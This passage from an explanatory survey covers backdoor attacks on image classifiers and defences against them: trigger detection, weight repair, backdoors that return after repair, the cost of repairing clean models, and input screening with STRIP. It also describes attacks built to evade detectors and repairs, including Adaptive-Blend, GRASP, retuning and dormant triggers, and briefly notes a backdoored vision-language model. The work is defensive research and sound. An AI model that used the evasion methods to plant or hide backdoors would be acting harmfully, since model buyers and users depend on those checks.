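Here φ converts the image into another representation, such as the strengths of the wave patterns that make it up. Adding a wave to the image changes every pixel but only a few of these strengths, so the mask m can be small after the conversion. UNICORN searches for φ, m and Δ together and uses the model's activations to separate the backdoor's effect from ordinary features. In tests with eight attacks, the triggers it reconstructed succeeded 95.6% of the time on average.

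That figure shows UNICORN can find working triggers in backdoored models, but a search this flexible may find them in clean models too. When Yang and colleagues ran it on clean CIFAR-10 models, it raised a false alarm in 48% of trials.

BTI-DBF, published in 2024, first identifies which activations the model needs to classify clean images correctly. It then trains a small network to alter images so that those activations stay much the same while the others change. If the altered images mostly end up in one class, that class is the suspected target. The original method always identifies a suspected target, even in a clean model, so Yang and colleagues had to add a threshold to use it for detecting backdoors. A low threshold still flagged every clean CIFAR-10 model. A stricter one, which required all the altered images to end up in one class, flagged 60% of the clean models and missed many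 more backdoors.

### Maximum-margin detection: no trigger to reconstruct

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, avoid making any assumption about how the trigger changes an image. They examine the margin, meaning the score for one class minus the highest score for any other. Because the trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, the model overfits to it. This raises the target class's score and lowers the others, so the largest margin that any input can produce should be unusually high for the target class. The test is:

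1. For a class c, start from an image of random pixels and adjust it step by step to increase the margin of c, keeping every pixel in its normal range. Do this from 30 starting images and keep the largest margin.
2. Repeat for every class.
3. Set aside the class with the largest margin, r, and fit a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive numbers) to the margins of the others.
4. Calculate p = 1 − H(r)^(K−1), where K is the number of classes and H(r) is the fitted probability of a margin no larger than r. If p is below 0.05, report a backdoor with that class as its target.

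The buyer can run this test without any clean images. But the image that produces the largest margin may not resemble the trigger, so the buyer can't rely on the test to learn what the trigger looks like.

A simplified model with linear scores shows why the margin grows. Let d be the target class's weights minus those of the image's true class. Suppose training gives every image a margin of at least τ in favour of its label. A clean image x then has d · x ≤ −τ. If a pattern v is added and the image is relabelled as the target class, d · (x + v) ≥ τ. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives d · v ≥ 2τ, so the pattern alone raises the target class's score relative to the true class's by at least twice the minimum margin.

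The same argument works for a blended trigger. Substituting x' = αk + (1 − α)x gives

d · k ≥ (2 − α)τ / α

which is 9τ at α = 0.2 and 99τ at α = 0.02. The fainter the pattern is in training, the more strongly the model has to respond to it, and the larger the margin when the search applies it at full strength. This agrees with the finding by Chen and colleagues that their model always identified the pattern image alone as the target person. Real networks aren't linear, so these multiples aren't predictions, but they suggest that a faint pattern would not evade this test merely by being faint. The original experiments did not check this for whole-image blends, because their blended trigger was a small patch of noise.

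A clean class can also have a large margin if its images are very similar, or if the training set contains far more images of some classes than of others. Wang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. In a backdoored model, such a class can keep the real target's margin from standing out.

### Class subspace orthogonalization

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (December 2025) address this problem with class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), an addition to existing detectors that suppresses each class's own features during the search. Every class's score depends on its ordinary features, but a target class's score also depends on the trigger. With the ordinary features suppressed, the search should have little left that can raise the score of a non-target class.

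Suppose, for example, that a model's scores are linear. A clean class has the weights (0, 6, 0), and the target class has the weights (4, 0, 3), where the 4 comes from its ordinary images and the 3 from the backdoor. If the input must have length 1, the highest possible score for each class is the length of its weight vector, which is 6 for the clean class and √(4² + 3²) = 5 for the target class. A detector that looks for the class with the highest possible score would therefore suspect the clean class. If the input must also be orthogonal to the class's own images, the clean class's highest score falls to 0 but the target class's falls only to 3, so the detector would suspect the target class.

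For a real network, the procedure is:

1. For each class, collect ten clean images and record their activations in the last convolutional layer.
2. Learn a mask v, with a value from 0 to 1 for each activation. The activations that v keeps should be enough for the model to recognise the class, and those it removes should not be.
3. Run an existing detector with a penalty for resembling the class. For maximum-margin detection, the search minimises −margin + λC, where C measures how similar the candidate image's activations are to the masked activations of the clean images. It is the average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers), with negative values set to zero.
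4. Compare the classes as the original detector would.

The penalty discourages ordinary features without forbidding them completely. In the main tests, λ was 400 for maximum-margin detection.

Yang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models for each attack, plus ten clean models. They ran every detector five times on each model and counted a detection only if it named the correct target class. They chose poisoning rates just high enough for the attack to succeed about 90% of the time, which makes detection harder than in most earlier papers.

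The table shows results on CIFAR-10. The blended patch is a 3×3 square of random colours at α = 0.2, and "one class" means the trigger is meant to work only on images from a single class.

| Detector | Clean images per class | Clean models passed | Chessboard, all classes | Chessboard, one class | Blended patch, all classes | Blended patch, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 10 | 52% | 52% | 28% | 76% | 28% |
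| BTI-DBF, low threshold | 250 | 0% | 100% | 86% | 100% | 74% |
| BTI-DBF, strict threshold | 250 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 48% | 44% |
| Neural Cleanse | 10 | 72% | 100% | 70% | 82% | 60% |
| Neural Cleanse + CSO | 10 | 70% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 76% |
| PT-RED | 100 | 62% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| PT-RED + CSO | 100 | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Maximum margin | 0 | 86% | 100% | 32% | 98% | 52% |
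| Maximum margin + CSO | 10 | 96% | 100% | 78% | 100% | 84% |

PT-RED searches for the smallest pattern that can be added to the pixels, which is also how the chessboard trigger is applied. It found the chessboard every time, even when the trigger was meant for one class, but it also raised false alarms on clean models in 38% of trials. Maximum margin with CSO had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 4%, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only ten clean models. It had a false-alarm rate of 14% on traffic signs and 12% on 40 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

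The blended patch provides little evidence about a pattern spread over a whole face. Its Neural Cleanse mask size is only 1.8 (nine pixels at 0.2 opacity), compared with 205 for a full-image blend of the same opacity. The chessboard covers the whole image, but it is extremely faint, and the attacker adds it to the pixels instead of blending it with them.

Tests against Adaptive-Blend, an attack by Qi and colleagues, provide better evidence. The attack makes the activations of poisoned images hard to separate from those of clean ones. It uses parts of the blended pattern in training and also puts the pattern on some images that keep their correct labels. The attack succeeded 90.6% of the time, and maximum margin with CSO detected it in 98% of trials on ten models. This is a strong result because the attack defeated several methods that had access to the training data, but it comes from a single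 dataset.

Yang and colleagues also designed an attack against CSO, called Adaptive-Blend-2. If CSO suppresses the target class's features, an attacker could try to build the trigger from those features. The attack used "dog" as the target class and a 16×16 picture of a dog's face as the pattern. Each poisoned image got a different 8×8 piece of the face, blended in at a ratio between 0.2 and 0.8. When the attack was used, the trigger was also 8×8 pixels, a sixteenth of the image.

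| Blend ratio | Attack success | Similarity to the dog class | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 0.40 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 90.4% | 0.40 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.54 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 0.52 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 99.9% | 0.60 | 96% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.53 | 96% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.64 | 90% |

For comparison, real dog images scored between 0.63 and 0.68 on the same similarity measure. At a ratio of 0.8, triggered images were almost as similar to dogs as dogs were to each other, yet CSO found the backdoor in 90% of trials. The dog's features were plainly visible at the higher ratios. Because the trigger was small and the ratio never went below 0.2, the experiment doesn't show how CSO handles a large, faint blend.

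Other attacks were harder to detect. In one, the attacker put an opaque patch on images of a single class and relabelled them, then put the same patch on an equal number of images from other classes without changing their labels. This teaches the model to respond to the patch only on the intended class, and it requires control of only the training data. Detection by maximum margin with CSO fell from 96% to 70%, and to 46% with three times as many correctly labelled patched images. Another attack, which requires control of the training process, trained the model to make the activations of poisoned and clean images indistinguishable. Maximum margin alone never detected this attack, and adding CSO raised detection to 40%.

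CSO detected the ordinary patch as often with five clean images per class as with ten, and it still detected the patch in 90% of trials when 30% of the clean images were mislabelled. But with only one image per class, it wrongly flagged 30% of clean models. A company that buys a lock trained to recognise its staff could easily take ten new photographs of each person.

### What TrojAI found over several years of testing

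TrojAI was a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It started in 2020, and its final report was published in January 2026. The organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks ranging from image classification to language. Research teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on models the teams had never seen. The detectors had to work without the models' training data, as a buyer would.

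Many image triggers were coloured polygons, and some worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. Others were photo filters, such as sepia, that changed the colour of the whole image. Reese and colleagues note that these filters are difficult for methods that look for a compact trigger, as most inversion methods do.

Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach. The organisers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the image-classification rounds, two teams' inversion methods had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.93, while a third team's had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.71. Each AUC covers a whole round, so none measures how well the methods handled filters alone.

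A buyer may not be able to match these results. For each of these rounds, the teams had between 288 and 1,104 example models to develop their detectors on. One team's method, TopoTrigger, reconstructs several possible triggers and passes their shapes and colours to a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored models. Its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of example models. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors easily overfitted to a particular round and were very sensitive to changes in the models' training settings and triggers.

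Some teams examined the weights without running the model. One method adds up the final-layer weights for each class. A backdoored model has to assign triggered images of every kind to the target class, so that class tends to have an unusually large total. Adding up weights is much faster than trigger inversion, but weight analysis worked best on small models with other models available for comparison and was much less effective on large ones.

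False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that behave much like backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans". Ex-Ray, one of the TrojAI methods, is meant to distinguish them from planted triggers. It finds the activations that distinguish two classes in clean images, and classifies a suspected trigger as natural if the trigger changes mostly the same activations. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%. A natural trigger can still be a security problem for a buyer, because someone could discover and use it.

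The programme also produced GRASP, an attack on trigger inversion. Trigger inversion searches for the trigger by following gradients, and it tends to succeed because a backdoored model's output changes slowly around triggered images, which gives the search a broad region to find. GRASP makes the output change more sharply there, so the search is more likely to miss the trigger even though the backdoor still works. Better search methods might counter GRASP, but cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test.

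## Removing a backdoor from a trained model, and what it costs

A buyer who finds or suspects a backdoor in a model can throw the model away or try to repair it. Repair methods change the weights until the trigger stops working, using a small set of trusted clean data to keep the model accurate on ordinary images. This set is too small to train a good model from scratch. Wu and colleagues divide the methods into those that change the network's structure, for instance by removing neurons, and those that adjust its weights through further training.

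### Fine-tuning and FT-SAM

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean images, in the hope that it stops responding to a trigger absent from them. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tests this on CIFAR-10 models with 10% of the training data poisoned, using a clean set equal to 5% of the training data (2,500 images). Fine-tuning cut the BadNets attack's success rate from 93.8% to 1.7%, but the blended attack's fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

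They think the blended backdoor survived because the model already classified the clean images correctly. The loss was low, so the gradients were tiny and the weights hardly moved. Neurons involved in the backdoor changed no more than other neurons, although the backdoor neurons tended to have larger weights.

Their method, FT-SAM, deliberately disturbs those large weights:

1. Take a batch of clean images and calculate the gradient g of the loss with respect to every weight.
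2. Temporarily shift the weights in a direction that raises the loss, by ε = ρT²g / ‖Tg‖. Here T holds the absolute size of each weight, and ρ sets the size of the shift.
3. Calculate the gradient again at the shifted weights.
4. Go back to the original weights and update them with this second gradient.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

Because T is squared, a weight of 2 shifts 16 times as far as a weight of 0.5 with the same gradient. The loss is higher at the shifted weights, so the second gradient is large enough to move the model away from its old solution. FT-SAM reduced the blended attack's success rate to 4.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.4%.

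### Removing neurons

Fine-Pruning assumes that triggered and clean images activate different neurons, as Gu and colleagues observed in their traffic-sign models:

1. Pass the clean images through the model and record how active each neuron is, usually in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the least active neurons until clean accuracy begins to suffer.
3. Fine-tune what is left on the clean images.

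This fails to the extent that the same neurons serve both the trigger and ordinary pictures. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks instead for neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights:

1. Give every neuron a mask value of 1, meaning that it is fully on.
2. Search for small changes to the neurons' weights that raise the loss on clean images as much as possible. In a backdoored model, such changes tend to push clean images towards the target class.
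3. Lower the mask values of some neurons so that the model stays accurate both with and without these changes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then remove the neurons whose mask value is below a threshold.

A threshold that is too low leaves the backdoor in place, and one that is too high removes neurons the model needs.

### Neural Attention Distillation

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) makes its own teacher:

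1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on the clean images. This copy is the teacher.
2. Pass clean images through both the teacher and the original model, which is the student.
3. Train the student to predict the correct labels, with a penalty for differences between the two models' attention maps. These maps show which parts of an image each layer responds to most strongly.

NAD's weakness is that its teacher is only a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning leaves most of the blended-trigger backdoor in place, so the student imitates a teacher that still has it. In the 2023 tests, the blended attack still succeeded 55.0% of the time after NAD.

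Distilling a model with clean data usually removes an artificial trigger because the clean images never contain it. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead chose triggers that already occur in many ordinary images and changed only the labels. Their backdoor still succeeded more than 96% of the time after distillation.

### Training against harmful changes

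I-BAU searches for image changes that mislead the model as a trigger would, and trains the model to resist them:

min_θ max_δ Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ, θ), with a limit on the size of δ

1. Search for a single change δ that raises the loss as much as possible when added to all the clean images.
2. Update the weights so that the model classifies the changed images correctly. The update allows for the fact that the most harmful δ will itself shift as the weights change.
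3. Repeat.

The change a blended trigger makes to an image depends partly on the image itself. The formula x' = αk + (1 − α)x can be rewritten as x' = x + α(k − x), where α(k − x) is the change. When α is low, this change varies little between images, so a single fixed addition δ can approximate it.

SAU also compares the model under repair with the original backdoored model. It searches for input changes that fool both, since these are more likely to exploit the backdoor than an ordinary weakness. It then trains the model under repair to stop making the same mistakes.

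### Logit-margin repulsion

Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, presented a newer repair at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. A logit is the score a model gives a class before it converts the scores into probabilities. A trigger works by raising the target class's logit above all the others, so the repair pushes that logit further down on clean images:

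1. Train the model to do badly on a few clean images until it is about as accurate as guessing. Treat the class that it now favours as the target class, c.
2. Train on clean images with three losses. The first is the ordinary loss, which leaves out images labelled c. The second is max(0, z_c − z_o + 3) for every image not labelled c, where z_c is the logit of class c and z_o is the highest logit of any other class. The third, with less weight, asks the correct class to lead all others by at least 0.5.
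3. Stop when the model recognises class c no better than by guessing, or after a set number of passes.
4. Compare the final layer's weights for class c before and after this training. Remove the activations whose weights changed most, since they probably carried the trigger's signal.
5. Fine-tune on all the clean images, including those of class c, to recover accuracy.

In the door-lock example, suppose a photograph of the receptionist scores 9 for the receptionist and 7 for the finance director. The second loss is 7 − 9 + 3 = 1, so training pushes the director's score down. The loss is zero once the receptionist's score is at least 3 higher than the director's.

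In a BadNets test designed so that ordinary fine-tuning would fail, Yang and colleagues found that raising the required lead from 1 to 10 cut the attack's success rate from 69.6% to 4.8% when they used only the first two losses. With all three losses and a lead of 10, the rate was 0.7%.

Step 1 identified the target class correctly in all their tests. But it would also pick out a class in a model with no backdoor, and the later steps would then needlessly suppress that class and have to retrain the model on it.

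### Results on the blended attack

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that developed FT-SAM, compared several of these repairs again in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. The table combines results from three papers, all on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the blended attack's success rate, then clean accuracy. The table includes Neural Cleanse because, after reconstructing a trigger, it can also repair the model by training it to ignore that trigger.

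| Repair | Zhu and colleagues, 2023 (5% clean data) | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 (5% clean data) | Yang and colleagues (1% clean data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7%, 93.4% | 100%, 91.0% | 100%, 96.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.2%, 92.5% | – | – |
| FT-SAM | 4.9%, 92.4% | – | – |
| Fine-Pruning | 8.3%, 92.6% | – | 9.4%, 95.5% |
| NAD | 55.0%, 92.1% | – | 3.5%, 95.5% |
| ANP | 57.4%, 93.0% | 4.3%, 85.1% | – |
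| Neural Cleanse | 84.3%, 91.9% | 0%, 90.6% | – |
| I-BAU | 6.0%, 88.2% | 46.4%, 90.0% | 17.2%, 86.9% |
| SAU | – | 8.0%, 85.5% | – |
| Logit-margin repulsion | – | – | 0.3%, 95.6% |

The first and last columns are for 10% poisoning. The papers list these results without a blend ratio, so a defender can't tell from them how well the repairs would work against a pattern blended in as faintly as 2%.

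The same method can look excellent in one paper and poor in another. For ANP and I-BAU, the first two columns suggest a trade-off between keeping clean accuracy and removing the backdoor. ANP lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points in 2023 and left most of the backdoor, but in 2026 it lowered accuracy by almost six points and removed nearly all of it. I-BAU removed more of the backdoor and lost more accuracy in 2023 than in 2026. Neural Cleanse can repair a model only if it first reconstructs the trigger well enough, which is uncertain when the trigger covers the whole image.

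The last column may overstate how well the repairs work. Yang and colleagues added their backdoors to models that were already trained, and a backdoor added late may be easier to remove than one learned from the start. Their default trigger is also a 3×3 patch in the corner, so their blended pattern may not have covered the whole image. Logit-margin repulsion was clearly the best repair in their comparison. On ImageNet, it reduced the blended attack's success rate to 0.9% with no loss of accuracy, while I-BAU left it at 90.4%.

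### Backdoors that come back

A repaired model may stop responding to the trigger while keeping most of what it learned about it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this with what they call a retuning attack:

1. Repair a backdoored model.
2. Assemble 1,000 training images, nearly all clean. The poisoned ones number less than 1% of those used in the original attack, which means fewer than 25 if the attacker had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10.
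3. Train the repaired model on these images for five passes and measure the attack's success rate again.

All five repairs tested, including ANP, I-BAU and FT-SAM, let the backdoor return quickly. After ANP, the backdoor's average success rate rose by about 82 percentage points. Models that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same treatment, so the repaired models must have retained some of it. The lock company could face this problem if it repaired a model and later fine-tuned it on photographs of new staff, a few of which the insider had altered.

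An attacker may be able to reactivate the backdoor without changing the repaired model. Min and colleagues trained a small network to produce a faint extra pattern, changing each pixel by at most 16 out of 255. When they added this pattern to triggered images, the repaired models responded much as they would have after retuning. The attack's success rate rose by 66 percentage points on average, while clean images with the extra pattern were still classified normally. The pattern worked less well on models repaired by a method other than the one it was built for, where the average success rate was 32.1%.

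To find out why the repairs were so shallow, the researchers mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the original:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

where W₀ is the backdoored model and W₁ the repaired one. For most repairs, the attack's success rate recovered to more than 20% as the mixture moved back past the halfway point. The exception was an idealised repair in which the defender knows the real trigger and trains on triggered images with correct labels. Its backdoor stayed inactive until more than 80% of the mixture came from the original model, and it also resisted retuning.

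Min and colleagues then proposed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which tries to get the same result without knowing the trigger:

1. Use BTI-DBF, the trigger-inversion method, to make imitation triggered images, and give them their correct labels.
2. Before each update, take a short step from the current weights back towards the original backdoored weights.
3. Calculate the gradient at that point, on both the imitation and the clean images, and use it to update the current weights.

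The model therefore learns to classify images correctly even when it is moved partway back to its old state. With 5% poisoning, PAM cut the blended attack's success rate from 100% to 1.7%, and retuning raised it only to 2.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.3%. With 10% poisoning, the success rate was 0.2% after the repair and 7.4% after retuning. These results may be slightly optimistic because the researchers used different step sizes for different attacks, which a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do. For such a defender, they suggest choosing the largest step that keeps clean accuracy above a set level.

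In 2026, Zhu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on PAM and found it much less reliable. They also tested it against Qi and colleagues' Adaptive-Blend attack. In the table, "repaired" and "retuned" give the attack's success rate after each step, and clean accuracy is measured after the repair.

| Repair | Blended: repaired | Blended: retuned | Blended: clean accuracy | Adaptive-Blend: repaired | Adaptive-Blend: retuned | Adaptive-Blend: clean accuracy |
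|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 91.0% | 84.9% | – | 90.6% |
| ANP | 4.3% | 27.5% | 85.0% | 17.3% | 62.6% | 87.3% |
| SAU | 8.0% | 45.2% | 85.5% | 5.5% | 72.9% | 84.1% |
| PAM | 0.4% | 20.0% | 88.1% | 54.7% | 72.5% | 85.4% |
| BI-BAU | 0.1% | 4.3% | 86.8% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 82.8% |
| Real trigger known | 0% | 0% | 88.4% | 0% | 0% | 87.0% |

SAU's result for Adaptive-Blend is the most misleading. A defender who measured only the 5.5% would have concluded that the backdoor was almost gone.

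Zhu and colleagues blame PAM's failures on its imitation triggers, because BTI-DBF struggles when the trigger's features overlap with ordinary ones. (Their own figures for BTI-DBF as a repair vary widely. One table gives the blended attack a success rate of 5.6% after the repair and another gives 82.6%.)

The BI-BAU method draws on research into why networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones. Forgetting is worst when the new task resembles the old one, so BI-BAU aims to train the model on a task that closely resembles the backdoor but has little in common with recognising ordinary pictures. It searches for changes to clean images that fool the original model and push its activations in the backdoor's direction, while preserving their main content. It then trains the model to classify the changed images correctly, with a penalty for altering weights that matter to clean accuracy.

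BI-BAU withstood retuning far better than the other practical methods, but it reduced clean accuracy by almost eight points in the Adaptive-Blend test. The loss was larger on a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, where repairing the blended backdoor reduced clean accuracy from 95.3% to 73.0%. A version of BI-BAU that uses the target class kept clean accuracy at 82.8%.

Larger models that handle both images and text have the same weakness. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate in LLaVA-1.5-7B after two pruning repairs. The paper's own method, OrthoPurify, removes whole directions from the weights instead of single neurons, and the backdoor returned much more slowly.

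Some attackers make a backdoor dormant from the start. In one attack tested by Yang and colleagues, the trigger worked only 0.4% of the time until the owner compressed the model by removing half its weights, after which it worked almost every time. Applying logit-margin repulsion before compression limited the trigger's success rate after compression to 1.5%, compared with 83.0% for Fine-Pruning and 76.2% for I-BAU. A buyer who plans to compress a model should therefore test the compressed version too.

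### What a repair does to a model without a backdoor

Papers usually measure a repair's cost by the clean accuracy that the backdoored model loses. But a buyer who isn't sure whether a model has a backdoor may end up repairing a perfectly good one. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measured what that would cost. The name refers to the weight of a container, which a scale subtracts to find the weight of its contents. They proceeded as follows:

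1. Train a model on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning.
2. Train a twin with the same settings and random seed but practically no poison. The BackdoorBench software refuses a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins usually had ten poisoned images among 50,000.
3. Check that the attack succeeds less than 5% of the time on the twin.
4. Run the same defence on both models and compare the clean accuracy they lose.

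The table shows the average loss in percentage points for the BadNets attack, over up to eleven runs. A negative number is a gain.

| Defence | Loss in the backdoored model | Loss in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 |

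Seven of the eight defences lowered the twin's score by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. The eighth, ABL, has no poisoned images to isolate in a clean dataset, so it unlearns good ones instead. Across all the attacks in the study, ABL destroyed 41 of 50 twins.

Some defences reduce the twin's accuracy more than the backdoored model's because the twin started out about two points more accurate. If a repair brings both models to a similar level, the twin's accuracy falls further. Fine-Pruning did not reduce the backdoored model's accuracy, but it reduced the twin's by a point.

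For a buyer who thinks a model has a backdoor with probability p, the expected loss is

(1 − p) × loss in the twin + p × loss in the backdoored model

At p = 0.1, this comes to 0.2 points for fine-tuning and 5.5 for I-BAU. The same formula gives a lower value for fine-tuning than for Fine-Pruning whenever p is below about 0.43.

The figures for ANP are too favourable because BackdoorBench picks the pruning threshold that works best on triggered test images, which a real defender doesn't have. With a threshold chosen without those images, ANP lowered the twin's accuracy by 6.44 points instead of 2.49.

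The amount of clean data also changes the bill. In separate tests on models without a backdoor, Fine-Pruning cost 3.79 points when the clean set was 1% of the training data but only 0.28 when it was the full size. The intensity of the repair matters too. With ten passes of fine-tuning, a learning rate of 0.01 never removed a BadNets backdoor in 14 runs. A rate of 0.05 removed it every time, at a cost of about 4.3 points. (The learning rate sets the size of each weight update.)

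### A benchmark setting that made repairs look free

Some published results show fine-tuning both removing a backdoor and improving clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced part of this apparent benefit to a configuration file. Training normally lowers the learning rate in stages, which helps the model reach a more accurate solution. For three of its sixteen attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), BackdoorBench cut training from the 600 to 1,000 passes in the attacks' original code to 100, but kept the old learning-rate schedule. The first reduction was due at pass 100, when training ended, so the rate never fell.

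These models were therefore undertrained, and fine-tuning completed their training. To confirm this, Xu and colleagues swapped the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets and ran fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD on the resulting models. The figures are averages over the three repair methods.

| Attack | Learning rate never falls | Learning rate falls normally |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 1.84-point gain | 0.78-point loss |
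| BadNets | 2.08-point gain | 0.50-point loss |

The repairs seemed to improve the model whenever the learning rate had stayed high, whatever the attack. They removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 tests with the normal learning-rate schedule, but in only 15 of 33 without it.

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite the benchmark. Two of them used results on the affected attacks to claim that their defences don't reduce accuracy. One reported a 3.4% gain on WaNet, but when Xu and colleagues ran its code on twins, the twins also gained accuracy, by 2.43 points. With the normal schedule, the twins lost 0.41 points. BackdoorBench trains its blended models with the normal schedule, so this error does not affect the accuracy losses published for them.

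### The same tests with a blended trigger

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with BackdoorBench's blended attack at 10% poisoning, using eight runs. They counted a backdoor as removed if the attack's success rate fell to 5% or less.

| Defence | Runs in which it removed the blended backdoor |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0 of 8 |
| NAD | 0 of 8 |
| Fine-Pruning | 0 of 8 |
| Neural Cleanse | 3 of 8 |
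| SAU | 4 of 8 |
| I-BAU | 5 of 8 |
| ANP | 6 of 8 |
| ABL | 8 of 8 |

Fine-tuning, NAD and Fine-Pruning removed BadNets in every run, but against the blended trigger they left average attack success rates of 87.5%, 67.6% and 13.0%, close to the 2023 results. These repairs are also among the least damaging to a clean model, so a buyer who chose one for that reason would probably be left with the blended backdoor.

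Where the other repairs worked, the twin's losses were again large: about 4.5 points for ANP, 3.9 for SAU, 5.5 for I-BAU and 27.8 for ABL. On BadNets, some pairs of defences swapped rank depending on whether the researchers measured the loss on the backdoored model or the twin. They could not confirm this for the blended attack because too few repairs succeeded, and they withdrew an earlier claim that the result also held there.

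With ten poisoned images, the BadNets twin had an attack success rate of 0.9%, about the same as a model that had never seen the patch. The blended twin, also trained with ten poisoned images (0.02% of CIFAR-10), had success rates between 11% and 16% in three runs, compared with 2–3% for models that had never seen the pattern. With three images the rate was still 5.8%, and Xu and colleagues had to cut the number to one before the twin counted as clean. A defender who filters a dataset but misses ten blended images may therefore still train a weak backdoor into the model.

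## Screening inputs while the model is in use

A face-recognition lock may still have a backdoor after the company has filtered its training data and repaired the model. The last chance to stop an attack is when somebody presents the trigger to the camera. Screening methods check each incoming image for a trigger before the door opens. Most of them alter the image or the model and watch whether the prediction changes. A prediction based on the person's face should change, but one based on a trigger often stays the same.

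### STRIP: mixing the input with clean images

The best-known method comes from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*. It needs the model's output probabilities and some clean images, but not the weights:

1. Make N copies of the incoming image and mix each one with a different clean image, chosen at random.
2. Run the model on every mixture and record the probabilities.
3. Calculate the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of class i. Average the results.
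4. Flag the input if the average is below a threshold.

Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it. Suppose the lock is trained to recognise only three people. When a stranger presents the trigger, the model might give a mixture probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so the entropy is 0.98 × 0.029 + 2 × 0.01 × 6.64, or 0.16 bits. Without the trigger, the mixture shows two overlapping faces and the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three classes.

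The entropy formula measures how confident the model is about each mixture, not whether its predictions agree. A model that confidently predicted a different label every time would also have low entropy. The method works because a model usually has low confidence when images overlap.

The defender can set the threshold using only clean images. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 would flag about 1% of them. At that threshold, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images. The tests used 100 mixtures per input, but ten were enough on traffic signs, where they added 6.1 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction.

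### What mixing does to a faint pattern

Mixing weakens the trigger along with everything else. Suppose the attacker blends a pattern k into a face x at α = 0.2, and the defender mixes the result half and half with a clean image c:

½(0.2k + 0.8x) + ½c = 0.1k + 0.4x + 0.5c

In the mixtures, the pattern's share falls from 0.2 to 0.1, which may be too little to activate the backdoor. In the 2017 face-recognition experiments, the same drop in opacity cut one cartoon attack's success rate by more than half. If the trigger stops working, the entropy of the model's predictions rises and the input looks clean. An opaque object, such as a pair of glasses, would still have a share of 0.5.

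This argument is limited because mixing also halves the strength of the original face. The pattern is therefore as strong as before relative to that face, and the only new interference comes from the added image. The argument also depends on the mixing weights. If the defender adds the two images at full strength instead of averaging them, the pattern stays at 0.2, although the brightest pixels are capped at their maximum value.

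Experiments have produced conflicting results on how serious the problem is. Gao and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty picture over whole CIFAR-10 images at α = 0.3, and every triggered image still had lower entropy than every clean one. The gap was tiny, though, with the highest triggered value at 0.0024 and the lowest clean value at 0.0035. With a smaller trigger at α = 0.1, STRIP missed 0.1% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean ones.

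Later researchers got much worse results with STRIP. Against a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, its AUC for telling triggered images from clean ones (0.5 is guessing) was 0.45 in *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) and 0.61 in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023). Differences in the trigger pattern, its opacity or the network could explain the gap, but a defender can't count on the 2019 results.

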